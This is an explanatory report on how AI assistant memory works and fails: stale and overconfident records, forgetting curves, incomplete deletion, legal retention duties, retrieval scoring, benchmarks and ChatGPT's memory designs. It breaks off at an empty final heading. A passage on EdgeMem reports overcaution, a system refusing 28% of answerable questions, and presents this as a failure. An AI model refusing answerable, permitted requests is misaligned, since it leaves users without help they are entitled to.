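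Memory products keep outdated facts when a correction never reaches the store. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Kwon fed Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, conversations in which someone mentioned that a colleague called Alice had become an administrator. If someone later said in the same conversation that she had lost that status, both products updated the record, and an agent that relied on it granted none of 16 requests that exceeded her real permissions. If she lost the status without anyone saying so in the conversation, both products kept the old fact, and the agent granted 69% of the requests with one product and 75% with the other. No software can record a change that nobody mentions, so an assistant should check an old record with the user before doing anything important with it.

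Many changes reach the assistant only indirectly. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. Nothing in the second message contradicts the first, but the assistant should stop suggesting cycle routes for a while. They built 400 such cases and tested each in three ways:

- They asked directly whether the old fact still held.
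- They asked for help in a way that assumed it did, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan.
- They made an ordinary request, such as one for this week's commute, and checked whether the answer took the change into account.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had the highest overall score among the existing models, at 55.2%. When the old and new messages concerned the same fact, such as the user's home city, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but resisted only 30% of the false assumptions. Memory software from 2025 scored much lower, with Mem0 at 8.3% and Zep, which organizes facts in a graph that tracks time, at 6.0%. However, both ran on an older, weaker model.

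When a new message arrived, LightMem, another memory system, found the outdated record in 60.5% of cases but flagged only 3.3% of those records for an update. When a record wasn't flagged, both the old and new versions stayed in the store, and the older one usually ranked first if a question mentioned the old situation.

Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMEM, makes this decision when new information arrives. It looks for old records that the information could affect, including ones on other subjects, then keeps each one, marks it stale, replaces it or marks the current situation as unknown. This raised the same older model's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain came mostly from direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored only 32% to 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

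The "unknown" mark is especially useful here. After the accident, the assistant doesn't know how the user gets to work, and guessing "by bus" would be a new mistake. Marking the cycling record stale makes more sense than deleting it, because the user's leg will probably heal.

Facts with an end date need less judgement, provided that software enforces the date. Panthi and colleagues gave models notes with a stated end month that had already passed, and the models used the expired fact in 59 or 60 of 60 cases. So if a record is marked "until 20 November", the software should stop showing it to the model from 21 November. The assistant can then ask whether the user has her own oven back, but it shouldn't assume so, because she may have stayed longer.

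### Inferences that turn into facts

A memory can also be wrong when it is first stored. Kwon found that Mem0 and LangMem turned a tentative remark about Alice's promotion into an unqualified statement every time, whereas a control that stored messages word for word never did.

The change in wording had a large effect. When an agent read "Alice's clearance is admin", it granted 81% of the test requests. Every request either exceeded her real permissions or depended on what they were. Most of the five models tested behaved similarly when the note attributed the claim to a user. With "Alice is probably an admin", the models granted 0% to 40% of the requests. Adding a separate "unverified" tag to a confident statement worked less reliably, and telling the models to distrust the memory made them refuse to decide even when it was right.

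Together, Kwon's two papers suggest storing certainty in a separate field, where it is more likely to survive, and having the software turn it back into a tentative sentence when the model reads the record. If the user has ordered three vegetarian meals, the model should read "May prefer vegetarian food (three orders in October, not confirmed)". The software should change this to "Is vegetarian" only if the user confirms it.

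Tentative wording can't help if the original speaker was confidently wrong, so Kwon recommends a second source for important decisions. Once the agent could also consult a reliable staff directory, it granted no requests wrongly and still approved the legitimate ones. For a personal assistant, the second source is often the user. If an assistant infers from a bakery request that an allergy is gone, it should ask before deleting the record, because an unnecessary question takes a few seconds and a wrong deletion could cause an allergic reaction.

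### Forgetting by disuse

An early and influential forgetting rule comes from Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, who built a memory for a companion chatbot. They borrowed it from Hermann Ebbinghaus, the psychologist who measured how quickly people forget what they have learned:

R = e^(−t/S)

R is retention, which the system treats roughly as the chance of keeping a record, t is the time since the last recall, and S is the strength of the memory. S starts at 1 for a new record. Each time the chatbot recalls the record, S rises by 1 and t resets to zero.

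If t is in days, a record that the chatbot has never recalled has a retention of e^(−2), or about 0.14, after two days. If the chatbot has recalled it once, S = 2, so retention two days after that recall is e^(−1), or about 0.37. Zhong and colleagues called the rule exploratory and highly simplified, and intended it mainly to make a companion seem more natural.

The rule suits preferences because how often one is used is a fair measure of its value. If the assistant applies the preference for short recipes on ten days, S reaches 11, and retention is still 0.53 a week after the last use. A preference that never comes up fades, and if the assistant forgets one too soon, the user only has to repeat it.

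An allergy is different because its importance depends on the harm from forgetting it, not on how often it comes up. If the user mentions a sesame allergy once and then asks only about work for a month, retention falls to e^(−30), or practically zero. The rule can also make a retrieval failure worse. If the software fails to connect a request for a salad dressing with the sesame record, it doesn't count a recall, so the record it missed becomes weaker.

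Temporary plans have the opposite problem, because the assistant can keep them too long. If it uses the microwave record daily from 4 to 20 November, S climbs to 18. A week after the user has gone home, retention is still 0.68, although the record is now wrong. The assistant should therefore forget a record through disuse only if losing it would do little harm. It should remove plans according to their dates and let the user decide about allergies and prohibitions.

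More recent work moves away from a single curve. CUPMEM retires a record when new information undermines it, even if the assistant used it recently. Zhang and colleagues tested puzzle-solving agents that could choose at each step whether to keep a raw record, delete it or combine it with others. These agents mostly kept the raw records and were twice as accurate as agents that had to combine records every time. The result suggests summarizing only when there is a reason to, though whether an assistant should have that much control over its own memory is also a safety question.

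### Why deletion is hard

Suppose a user tells a work assistant that she is planning to leave her job, then asks it to forget that. The transcript contains her message and the assistant's reply about notice periods. Last night's synthesis describes her as "considering a career move". A search index holds numerical versions of all three, and the provider's backups hold copies of everything.

Deleting a fact from one place can leave it in others. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that removing a fact from ChatGPT's memory summary doesn't guarantee that it is removed from the chat history. Deleting individual messages isn't enough either, because later replies can reveal what they contained. In one example, the messages that gave a user's location were deleted, but a reader could still infer it from later messages. If a transcript survives, the next synthesis may also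 extract the deleted fact again.

Derived records are a large part of the problem. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) planted 35 secrets in conversations, and the model that wrote the memories copied 14 of the secrets word for word into derived records. After an ordinary deletion, which hides a record but can leave its data on the disk, someone with access to all the files could recover all 35.

The paper's remedy is to encrypt each record with a key that depends on the keys of the records it came from. Destroying the key to the original message then makes everything derived from it unreadable. This left none of the 35 secrets recoverable, whereas giving each record its own independent key left 22 recoverable. In principle it also makes copies in encrypted backups unreadable, as long as nobody has backed up the old keys. But it also destroys a lot of material that didn't need to be deleted. A typical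 summary in the study drew on more than a hundred messages, so forgetting 1% of the messages erased 74.8% of the derived memories. The software would then have to rebuild those summaries from the remaining messages.

Keeping track of sources helps even without encryption. *MemLeak* (2026) tested assistants that store both text and images, and found that deleting the records linked to a fact reduced leaks from 48.7% to 12.0%. A second model then checked the remaining images for clues, which cut leaks to 2.0%, but it flagged 21% of those images for removal.

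An assistant may be able to infer a secret even after every copy of it has been deleted. If a user deletes her plan to change jobs, the assistant may still know that she updated her CV, asked about her pension and booked a train to a competitor's office. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets with related clues like these, then deleted each message that stated the secret and everything derived from it. A model given the remaining clues could still work out the secret in 85% to 99% of cases. After a model chose ten more messages to delete, this fell to between 39% and 76%.

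These rates are high partly because the researchers designed every trail of clues to reveal the secret, and an ordinary secret may leave fewer clues. Deleting three messages would have been enough on average, but the software had trouble finding the right ones because they didn't resemble the request. Asking the assistant is also a poor way to check a deletion. In one configuration, its search led to the secret only 10.3% of the time, while the stored clues were enough to reveal it 44.3% of the time.

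Commercial assistants have the same difficulty. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and memories from their test accounts in June and July 2026, waited 48 hours and then asked about the deleted facts. On average, ChatGPT still revealed the fact in 17.8% of its answers, Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%. The study used free accounts for only two invented people, and a longer wait might have produced lower figures. But a user who presses "delete" reasonably expects the assistant to stop using the information at once. Users also can't delete details that are hidden from them, and specific questions revealed about 20 percentage points more of the test details than the visible memory showed.

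*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent memory, adds that the pattern of deletions can itself leak information. A note such as "Never mention her job search" still records the job search. Deleting the original message instead is better, because the software then can't relearn the fact from it.

To delete a record, the software should stop using it immediately, follow its links to every derived record, and rebuild or delete each one. It should also keep a list of deleted record numbers, without the records' contents, and use it to delete those records again whenever engineers restore a backup. The assistant can then tell the user truthfully which copies remain and when they will be deleted.

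### Retention orders and the right to erasure

Sometimes a company is legally barred from deleting data, even if the user asks. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the case ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of chats that users had deleted. The duty to keep new logs ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already preserved.

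The dispute then turned to who could read the preserved logs. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that the news organizations first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of logs, and the two sides settled on a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later tried to hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce the whole sample. He accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules protected it well enough. Memory makes users' privacy harder to protect, because a personalized reply can mention someone's town, job and illness together even after software has removed their name.

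In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In August, OpenAI denied that it had violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The main copyright question was still open on 2 November, and the publishers were waiting for a ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

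Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data "without undue delay" in certain situations. The most relevant to an assistant's memory are when the company no longer needs the data, when the user has withdrawn her consent and the company has no other legal basis for processing it, and when the company has processed the data unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so the right covers summaries, inferences and search-index entries as well as the original message. The regulation has no general exemption for backups.

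Saved memories are usually kept in searchable storage, as Loomba and Leong note, so a provider can hardly argue that it can't find them. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to require functional deletion, meaning that deleted information can't affect any later reply or action. This is a useful minimum, but a fact that the assistant never uses may still be on a disk, where an intruder or a court could reach it.

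The right also has exceptions, including for legal claims and for duties under the law of the EU or a member state. An American court order does not by itself create such a duty. A company that keeps a European user's deleted chats to comply with an American order would therefore probably have to rely on the exception for legal claims, which covers only what the claim requires. The company should therefore move the preserved chats to a separate archive that the assistant and its background synthesis cannot read.

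## Finding the right memory in a later conversation

A record helps only if it is in the model's context when it is needed. Software can put all the records in every prompt, search them and add only those that look relevant, or give the model tools to search past conversations itself. Most products will need more than one of these, because each suits a different kind of request.

### The whole store in every prompt

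At the start of a conversation, the software writes every saved record into the model's instructions as a list, then adds the user's message. The model reads everything and selects what to use, so there is no search step that could miss a relevant record. Leading assistants usually work this way, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which relies on instructions that people have extracted from the products.

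Adding every stored memory to the prompt costs almost nothing when the memories are short records. Ten records of 20 tokens each add 200 tokens, which would cost $0.0004 per message at an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens. Adding 500 past chats of 3,000 tokens each would take 1.5 million tokens, which would cost $3 per message and may not fit in the context window.

Models also read long histories less accurately than short ones. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on questions about a user's past chats. The model answered 87.0% correctly when given only the chats containing the evidence, but 60.6% when given a whole history of about 115,000 tokens. Newer models handle long inputs better, but reading the whole history still costs more with every chat.

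This design therefore needs a small store and a way to keep it small. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index at the start of each session, according to *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026). If an allergy is recorded on line 201, the agent won't see it unless it opens the file.

### Searching the store

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means searching a collection of text and adding the best matches to the prompt before the model answers. Wu and colleagues divide the work into three stages:

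1. Indexing: the software cuts past conversations into pieces and converts each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Retrieval: it converts the new message into an embedding and picks the pieces with the most similar numbers. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.
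3. Reading: it puts the best few pieces in the context window, and the model uses them to answer.

GPT-4o did better when each stored piece was one message and its reply than when it was an entire conversation. Replacing the original text with extracted facts generally made answers worse because details were lost, although it helped with questions that combined several conversations. Keeping the original text and attaching the extracted facts as extra material to search raised accuracy by an average of 5.4%.

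Searching by similarity handles time poorly, because "Which restaurant did you recommend last weekend?" resembles every past chat about restaurants. Wu and colleagues had a model turn phrases like "last weekend" into a range of dates, so that the software could ignore conversations outside it. This improved the search when the model was GPT-4o, but a small Llama model often invented dates or missed the time reference. The assistant can also fail when it reads what the search found. Even when given exactly the right conversations, GPT-4o scored up to 10 percentage points lower if they were presented poorly.

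Sometimes a search finds none of the relevant conversations. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) examines the question "How many different doctors did I visit?", asked about a history of 45 conversations. The answer is three, but neither keyword search nor embedding search found any of the conversations that mentioned those doctors. A simple system that read the ten best matches replied that there was no record of any doctor's visit. A broader search found all three conversations, and Claude Opus then counted correctly, ignoring a colonoscopy that the user was only considering. The case is unusual, but the first answer would have looked reasonable to anyone who had forgotten the visits.

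A search can also return facts about the wrong person. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put ten sets of conversations in one store, and some of the speakers shared a name. For questions about these speakers, 54.3% of the prompts contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering by the person the speaker was talking to reduced this to 30.1%. A family that shares an assistant needs separate stores, or at least reliable labels of who said what.

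### A score for recency, importance and relevance

Similarity doesn't have to be the only criterion. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues built a simulated village whose characters stored their experiences as text. Their software ranked each memory by

score = recency + importance + relevance

The software scores each memory by adding its recency, importance and relevance with equal weight. Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of hours since the software last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model gives the memory when the software stores it. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. Before adding the three values, the software rescales each so that the lowest among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

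*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. The scheme can fail badly in a personal assistant. In this invented example, a user asks for a salad dressing, and the prompt has room for two of the three memories stored about her. Each cell gives the raw value, then the rescaled one.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
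| Is allergic to sesame (last used 60 days ago) | 0.001 → 0 | 9 → 1 | 0.40 → 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Likes lemon dressing (last used 2 days ago) | 0.79 → 0.89 | 2 → 0 | 0.80 → 1 | 1.89 |
| Has split up with her partner (last used yesterday) | 0.89 → 1 | 8 → 0.86 | 0.10 → 0 | 1.86 |

The software chooses the lemon dressing and the breakup. The model might then suggest lemon and tahini, which contains sesame.

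The breakup ranks above the allergy because recency and importance together can outweigh a complete lack of relevance. Doubling the weight on relevance would only make their scores equal. The original prompt rates memories by how "poignant" they are, which makes sense for fictional villagers, and gives a breakup as an example of a 10. A sesame allergy isn't poignant, so its importance rating of 9 is also generous.

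Rescaling also means that adding a memory can change the order of existing ones, even when they stay the same. If the store gains a fourth memory with a similarity of 0.90, the lemon dressing's relevance falls to 0.88 and its score to 1.76, which is below the breakup's. Different weights might fix one of these cases and break another. This is one more reason to keep allergies and prohibitions permanently in the prompt and use scores only to choose among the other records.

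### Letting the model manage its own memory

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) did much to develop the idea that a model could manage its own memory. It compares the context window to a computer's main memory and outside storage to its disk. An operating system moves data between the two so that programs seem to have more memory than they do. In MemGPT, the language model decides what to move between its context window and outside storage.

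In MemGPT, the context window holds fixed instructions, a small notepad for key facts about the user, and recent messages with a summary of older ones. A database of every message and an archive for longer notes are kept outside the window. When the window is about 70% full, the software warns the model, which can then save anything important to the notepad or the archive. When the window is full, the software removes perhaps half of the messages and updates the summary. The originals stay in the database, where the model can later search them, one page of results at a time, before it replies. MemGPT can also run on a timer, which lets it act without a message from the user.

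MemGPT raised GPT-4's accuracy from 32.1% to 92.5% on questions about five earlier chat sessions. Without MemGPT, GPT-4 saw only a summary of those sessions. Each session had about a dozen messages, so by Packer and colleagues' estimate of 50 tokens per message, the whole history was roughly 3,000 tokens and would have fitted in GPT-4's context window. The result is good evidence that searching the original messages works better than reading a summary, but it doesn't show that a model needs outside storage for a history this short.

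MemGPT later became a commercial platform called Letta, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). Many systems from 2025 added more structure. *ThinkFlow* (2026) describes how Mem0 extracts facts and decides whether to add, change or remove each one, A-Mem writes short notes with tags and keywords, and MemoryOS sorts conversations into short-, mid- and long-term storage. In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a simpler tool that lets Claude view, create, edit and delete files in a memory folder. Rijo reports that in Anthropic's internal test, using this tool and automatically clearing old search results from the context window improved performance by 39%. Clearing alone improved it by 29%, so the files account for a fairly small part of the gain.

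Some 2026 systems drop the structure altogether. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, keep a complete plain-text log and let the model search it with grep, a standard program that finds lines matching a pattern. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to summarize its context window when it filled up and search the log when the summary wasn't enough. On long lists of records and service logs, it answered 95% to 97% of the questions correctly, while versions that only summarized or hid old material reached at most 21%. These questions asked for exact values and counts, which suits grep well. On research questions that the model was given at the start, the gain over summarizing was smaller, at 8.8 percentage points. For a personal assistant, a complete log has the same privacy and deletion problems as any full transcript.

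### Keywords, embeddings and the cost of looking

When a model searches past chats, it usually starts by guessing search terms. It tries other terms if the results look wrong, opens a promising conversation and stops when it seems to have enough information. Claude's chat search, covered in the next section, works this way.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared keyword search with embedding search on 116 questions from LongMemEval. When the results appeared directly in the conversation, keyword search scored higher with all ten combinations of model and surrounding software. In Chronos, the researchers' own software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% with keyword search and 83.6% with embedding search. In Claude Code, it scored 76.7% and 75.0%, respectively.

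Keyword search does well here because the answers are often exact dates, numbers or names. It fails when the model can't guess the user's words. If she wrote "my knee is playing up", a search for "injury" finds nothing. Embeddings may connect the two, but they also bring back passages that share a topic with the question and don't answer it.

The study is weaker evidence for keyword search than it first appears. Chronos started the model with 15 results from embedding search, even in the keyword condition. Claude Opus 4.6 with keyword search in Claude Code also scored 76.7% in one experiment and 94.0% in another, although it had the full history in both. A difference of a few points between search methods therefore means little.

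How the model receives search results can matter more than which of the two search methods it uses. GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 93.1% when keyword search results appeared in the conversation, but 55.2% when the software saved them to a file that the model had to open. Sen and colleagues suggest that the extra steps of finding, reading and using the file gave the model more chances to fail.

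Model-run search is also expensive. In *LMEB* (2026), a model searching with grep used an average of 80,300 tokens for a simple question and 208,600 for one that combined several memories. It ranked the right records better than a conventional embedding search did, by 5.0 points out of 100 on the simple questions and 7.7 on the combined ones, but it had the help of a much larger model. The table uses the same illustrative price of $2 per million tokens.

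| What the model reads | Tokens | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Ten saved records of 20 tokens | 200 | $0.0004 |
| Ten retrieved passages of 400 tokens | 4,000 | $0.008 |
| Model-run search, simple question | 80,300 | $0.16 |
| Model-run search, several memories | 208,600 | $0.42 |
| 500 full chats of 3,000 tokens | 1,500,000 | $3.00 |

Actual prices vary a lot, and providers often charge less for text they have recently processed. Still, it would be wasteful to use 80,000 tokens checking for memories every time someone asks for a synonym. Model-run search makes more sense when the user clearly refers to an earlier conversation, or when a cheap search has found something promising but incomplete.

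### How researchers test recall

Two benchmarks dominate published comparisons. The older is LoCoMo, which Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. They had pairs of AI characters with invented lives chat over as many as 35 sessions, and people then corrected the conversations. LoCoMo tests whether a system can answer questions about a conversation, summarize the events in a character's life and continue a conversation that includes images. Some questions can be answered from a single session, while others require combining several sessions, reasoning about time or using general knowledge. The system must also recognize questions that the conversation doesn't answer.

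In the original LoCoMo results, long context windows and retrieval improved the models' answers by 22% to 66%, but the models still trailed people by 56% overall and by 73% on questions about time. However, an average LoCoMo conversation has about 9,000 tokens, so a current model can read all of it at once. LoCoMo therefore no longer tests whether a system can find a fact in years of chats.

Wu and colleagues designed LongMemEval to be closer to the use of a real assistant. Its 500 questions test five abilities:

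- recalling a detail that the user or the assistant mentioned
- combining information from several conversations
- noticing that a fact has changed
- reasoning about dates
- declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the information

The user often reveals a fact in passing. For example, someone asking for help with car insurance might mention that the car is new. The researchers hide the relevant conversations among unrelated ones, creating a history of either about 115,000 tokens or 1.5 million tokens across 500 sessions.

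In August 2024, they also tested two commercial assistants by hand, using 97 questions with only three to six chat sessions each. ChatGPT with GPT-4o scored 57.7%, compared with 91.8% when GPT-4o could read the same chats directly. Coze, an assistant platform, scored 33.0% with the same model. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on, and Coze often failed to save facts the user mentioned indirectly. OpenAI has since published its own evaluation, which the next section covers.

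Scores on the shorter version are now close to the maximum. Chanhnourack's system answered 479 of the 500 questions correctly in one run and 475 in another, and Chronos had reported 478 in March 2026. These differences are too small to rank the systems. When the same AI judge re-marked the answers that had scored 479, three verdicts changed and the score became 478. Chanhnourack also developed the system on all 500 questions, so it might do worse on new ones.

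Some published scores aren't comparable. One reported score of 481 came from a version of the test that contained only the conversations that held the evidence, which removes most of the searching. Another system's 94.87% was an average of its scores on each question type, and its raw score was 468, or 93.6%.

The model that reads the retrieved text also affects the score. With the same model reading, Chanhnourack's full retrieval system scored 474 and a simple baseline scored 454. Given the same retrieved text, different models scored from 93 to 479, although their tools and settings also differed. *Memanto* (2026) likewise warns that scores increasingly reflect the model's reasoning more than the memory's design. A company that upgrades its model could easily mistake a higher score for better memory.

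Newer benchmarks are harder in different ways. BEAM extends conversations to 10 million tokens. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) requires answers that combine information from several sessions without using facts that are no longer valid. *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can learn how a particular workplace's websites behave from records of up to 500 earlier tasks and 115 million tokens.

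On LongMemEval-V2, a coding agent that searched the records as files scored 72.5%, while the strongest conventional retrieval system scored 48.5%. The agent took roughly two minutes per question. People might wait that long for help with a difficult procedure, but few would for a restaurant's name. The benchmark is also weak evidence of how well a system remembers a person, because its histories record an agent's work on websites.

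### What a recall score leaves out

Only 30 of LongMemEval's 500 questions test whether a system can decline to answer. A system that never declined could therefore still score 94% by answering the rest correctly. LoCoMo has proportionally more unanswerable questions, 446 out of 1,986, but researchers often leave them out. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) omits them because most of the systems in its comparison do not support them.

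A highly accurate system can still fail to detect its own errors. *Ground Truth First* (2026) found that 93.9% of its most accurate system's errors were specific wrong answers, compared with 62.7% for its least accurate one. Users would have had more trouble spotting the most accurate system's errors, though there were fewer of them.

Recalling a fact is also different from acting on it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) gives agents tasks in a simulated world and checks the final state of that world. When a client has changed her delivery address, the agent passes only if the parcel goes to the new one. The agent could pass an ordinary recall test by reciting the new address, even if it then sent the parcel to the old one.

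LongMemEval's answers are all facts that someone stated in the conversation. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that recalling such facts doesn't test whether a system understands how a person reasons. An assistant might remember that a user turned down three jobs without noticing that she always refuses long commutes. Such inferences can be wrong and intrusive, so it isn't obvious that every assistant should make them. A recall score also doesn't measure whether the assistant should have mentioned a fact it recalled correctly.

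### Returning to an earlier conversation

A user who writes "Let's get back to the kitchen" in September wants to continue a project she discussed in nine chats between February and April. The assistant has to work out which kitchen she means, what she decided, what she left open and what may have changed since.

*RealMem* (2026) tests assistants on projects that continue over many sessions. Users ask the assistant to recall earlier decisions, resolve conflicts in a schedule, update a plan, or anticipate what they need next. Leading memory systems struggled to keep a project coherent. One likely reason is that a search for the passages most similar to "kitchen" may return an early chat about ideas the user later rejected. For a project, the software should find the latest conversation first and work backwards. Saving a short note of the decisions, open questions and next step at the end of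 each session would also help.

The assistant should also link to the original chats. "You chose oak worktops on 14 April" is much easier to check if the user can open that conversation. *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant meant to help people live independently, attaches a source to each answer showing the conversation and moment it came from. Even when the linked conversation exists, the model may have misread it, so the link should open at the relevant message.

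Old decisions and current ones can be hard to tell apart because they use nearly the same words. *PERSIST* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with spoken conversations and questions such as "When did I originally plan to leave?" A standard embedding search produced correct answers to 83.0% of simple recall questions, but only 42.0% of questions about the latest version of a plan and 30.1% of those about how it had changed. A search that also used the speaker and the time scored 85.6%, 82.0% and 75.9%. The software shouldn't simply delete the old plan, because a user may want to know why she abandoned it.

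Retrieving both the old and new versions of a fact can lead a model to give the outdated answer. In an exploratory experiment in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a model answered 74 questions about facts that had changed. It gave no outdated answers when it saw only the latest record, 16 when it saw both versions, and 27 when the software added two unrelated records. The prompt encouraged the model to say "unknown", so these numbers would probably differ with other prompts. A product should still label the old record as superseded before the model reads it.

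Some changes aren't recorded in the memory store. A builder's quote from April may have expired by September, and the user may have moved house. Chao and colleagues found that assistants often miss even the changes that a user mentions indirectly. After five months, the assistant should briefly restate the plan with its dates and ask whether the budget and the builder are still the same, but it doesn't need to ask again about the tile colour.

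Sometimes the memory store doesn't contain the right conversation. Search software normally returns its best matches even if they are poor, and the model may base an answer on them. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, a search without a minimum standard returned nothing for only 7.3% of the requests that its store couldn't answer. *REMORA* tells the model to answer from the retrieved records or say that the memory isn't available. It names a firm cut-off on search scores as the main improvement still to make, because the model would then no longer have to decide whether the records are good enough. But *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* tried a related rule on LoCoMo and found no setting that rejected unanswerable requests without losing too many useful memories.

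Refusing too often is also a failure. *EdgeMem* (2026) declined unanswerable questions far more reliably than its competitors, but it also declined 28.0% of the answerable ones. With the same evidence and a less restrictive prompt, its score on the answerable questions rose by only about eight points, so it would probably have answered most of the questions it declined incorrectly.

The right level of caution depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the answer is correct, w the harm of a wrong answer and r the harm of an unnecessary refusal. The assistant should answer if

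p > w / (w + r)

For a paint colour, a wrong answer and a refusal might be equally harmful, so the assistant should answer if it is more likely right than wrong. For a medicine dose, a wrong answer might be 19 times as bad as a refusal, so the assistant should be at least 95% sure before answering. In practice, the probability of being right is hard to estimate, so for something like a dose the assistant should show the original message instead of relying on its own confidence.

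When a search finds nothing, the assistant should say "I couldn't find a chat about the kitchen" rather than "We haven't discussed your kitchen", which may be false. The user may have deleted the chat, held it in a temporary mode that saves nothing, or called the room "the extension". The assistant can say what it searched for and ask for another word or a rough date. If the second search also fails, it should offer to start again from whatever the user remembers, without inventing the missing details.

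## How ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants remember

If a user mentions a peanut allergy while planning a flight, the leading assistants would treat it differently. ChatGPT can include it in a description of her that a background process keeps rewriting, and Gemini can add it to a profile built from her chats. Claude shouldn't save it by default, because Anthropic treats health as a sensitive topic. All three companies changed their memory designs or controls during 2026, so advice from even a year ago is often out of date.

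### ChatGPT: from a list of notes to a rewritten profile

OpenAI launched saved memories in ChatGPT in April 2024. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of its newest design, the model wrote these memories as notes only during a chat and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Dash and colleagues found that it also wrote many notes nobody had asked for. The notes also went out of date, because nothing revised them after an event such as the trip was over.

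In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as the saved list. It did this with the first version of its memory synthesis, which it calls "dreaming". OpenAI concedes that this version was never good enough to work without the list.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the memory released in June 2026 as a prose profile, divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. ChatGPT also revises memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI began with paying users in the United States. It says it could extend the feature to free users because it had cut the computing needed to serve them by a factor of about five. Where the option is available, users can switch back to the old list of memories.

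Repeated rewriting can lose details, as Zhang and colleagues showed with their puzzle notes. OpenAI's process refers back to the chat history, which should help, but the company doesn't explain how much of that history the process rereads for each update.

In addition to the profile, ChatGPT can use past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region (OpenAI, *Memory in ChatGPT*). It looks for relevant material when that is likely to improve a reply, and doesn't search the whole history every time. It can also use memories when it writes a web search. If a user asks for a restaurant, ChatGPT may include her diet or location in the query, so it can send a stored fact outside the conversation without mentioning it in the reply.

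On a Mac, some paying ChatGPT users can add Computer History, which records what they do in selected apps and websites. It is off by default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that it logs interaction events but takes no screenshots or audio, and that users can inspect and delete items on its timeline. ChatGPT's memory can therefore include things that the user never typed into a chat.

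### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI set three goals for ChatGPT's memory. It should remember facts the user has shared, so that an underwater photographer can ask what to buy for "my setup" without listing her equipment again. It should follow preferences and constraints, such as by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. It should also account for the passage of time, so that it stops recommending takeaways in Singapore after the user has flown home.

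For each goal, OpenAI tested the 2024, 2025 and 2026 designs on prompts that ChatGPT could answer well only by using the right memory. The Decoder reports that the success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5% to 67.9% and then to 82.8%. The score for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for keeping up with time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

The gains are large and plausible, since the old list had no mechanism for detecting that a trip had ended. But the newest version still failed about one factual prompt in six and more than one preference prompt in four. That failure rate may be tolerable for hotel preferences but would not be for an allergy, and a combined score doesn't show whether ChatGPT follows medical constraints more reliably than other preferences.

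OpenAI was also testing its own product, on prompts it designed. It published only examples from the test, so outsiders can't repeat it. If the three designs ran on different language models, the better models probably account for some of the improvement. Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT independently in 2024, but they used different questions, so their results can't be compared with OpenAI's.

One of OpenAI's own examples suggests a drawback of memory that these scores would not measure. When a user asked for help planning a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT without memory sent her to a famous hawker centre, a hall of cheap food stalls, on the first evening. With memory, it ranked hawker centres last because she dislikes cramped seating. She might be grateful, or she might have put up with a crowded table to try the city's best-known food. A test of whether the assistant follows preferences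 would count the second answer as a success either way. None of the three goals covers when ChatGPT should leave a memory unused, and measuring that would require a different kind of test.

### What users could not see

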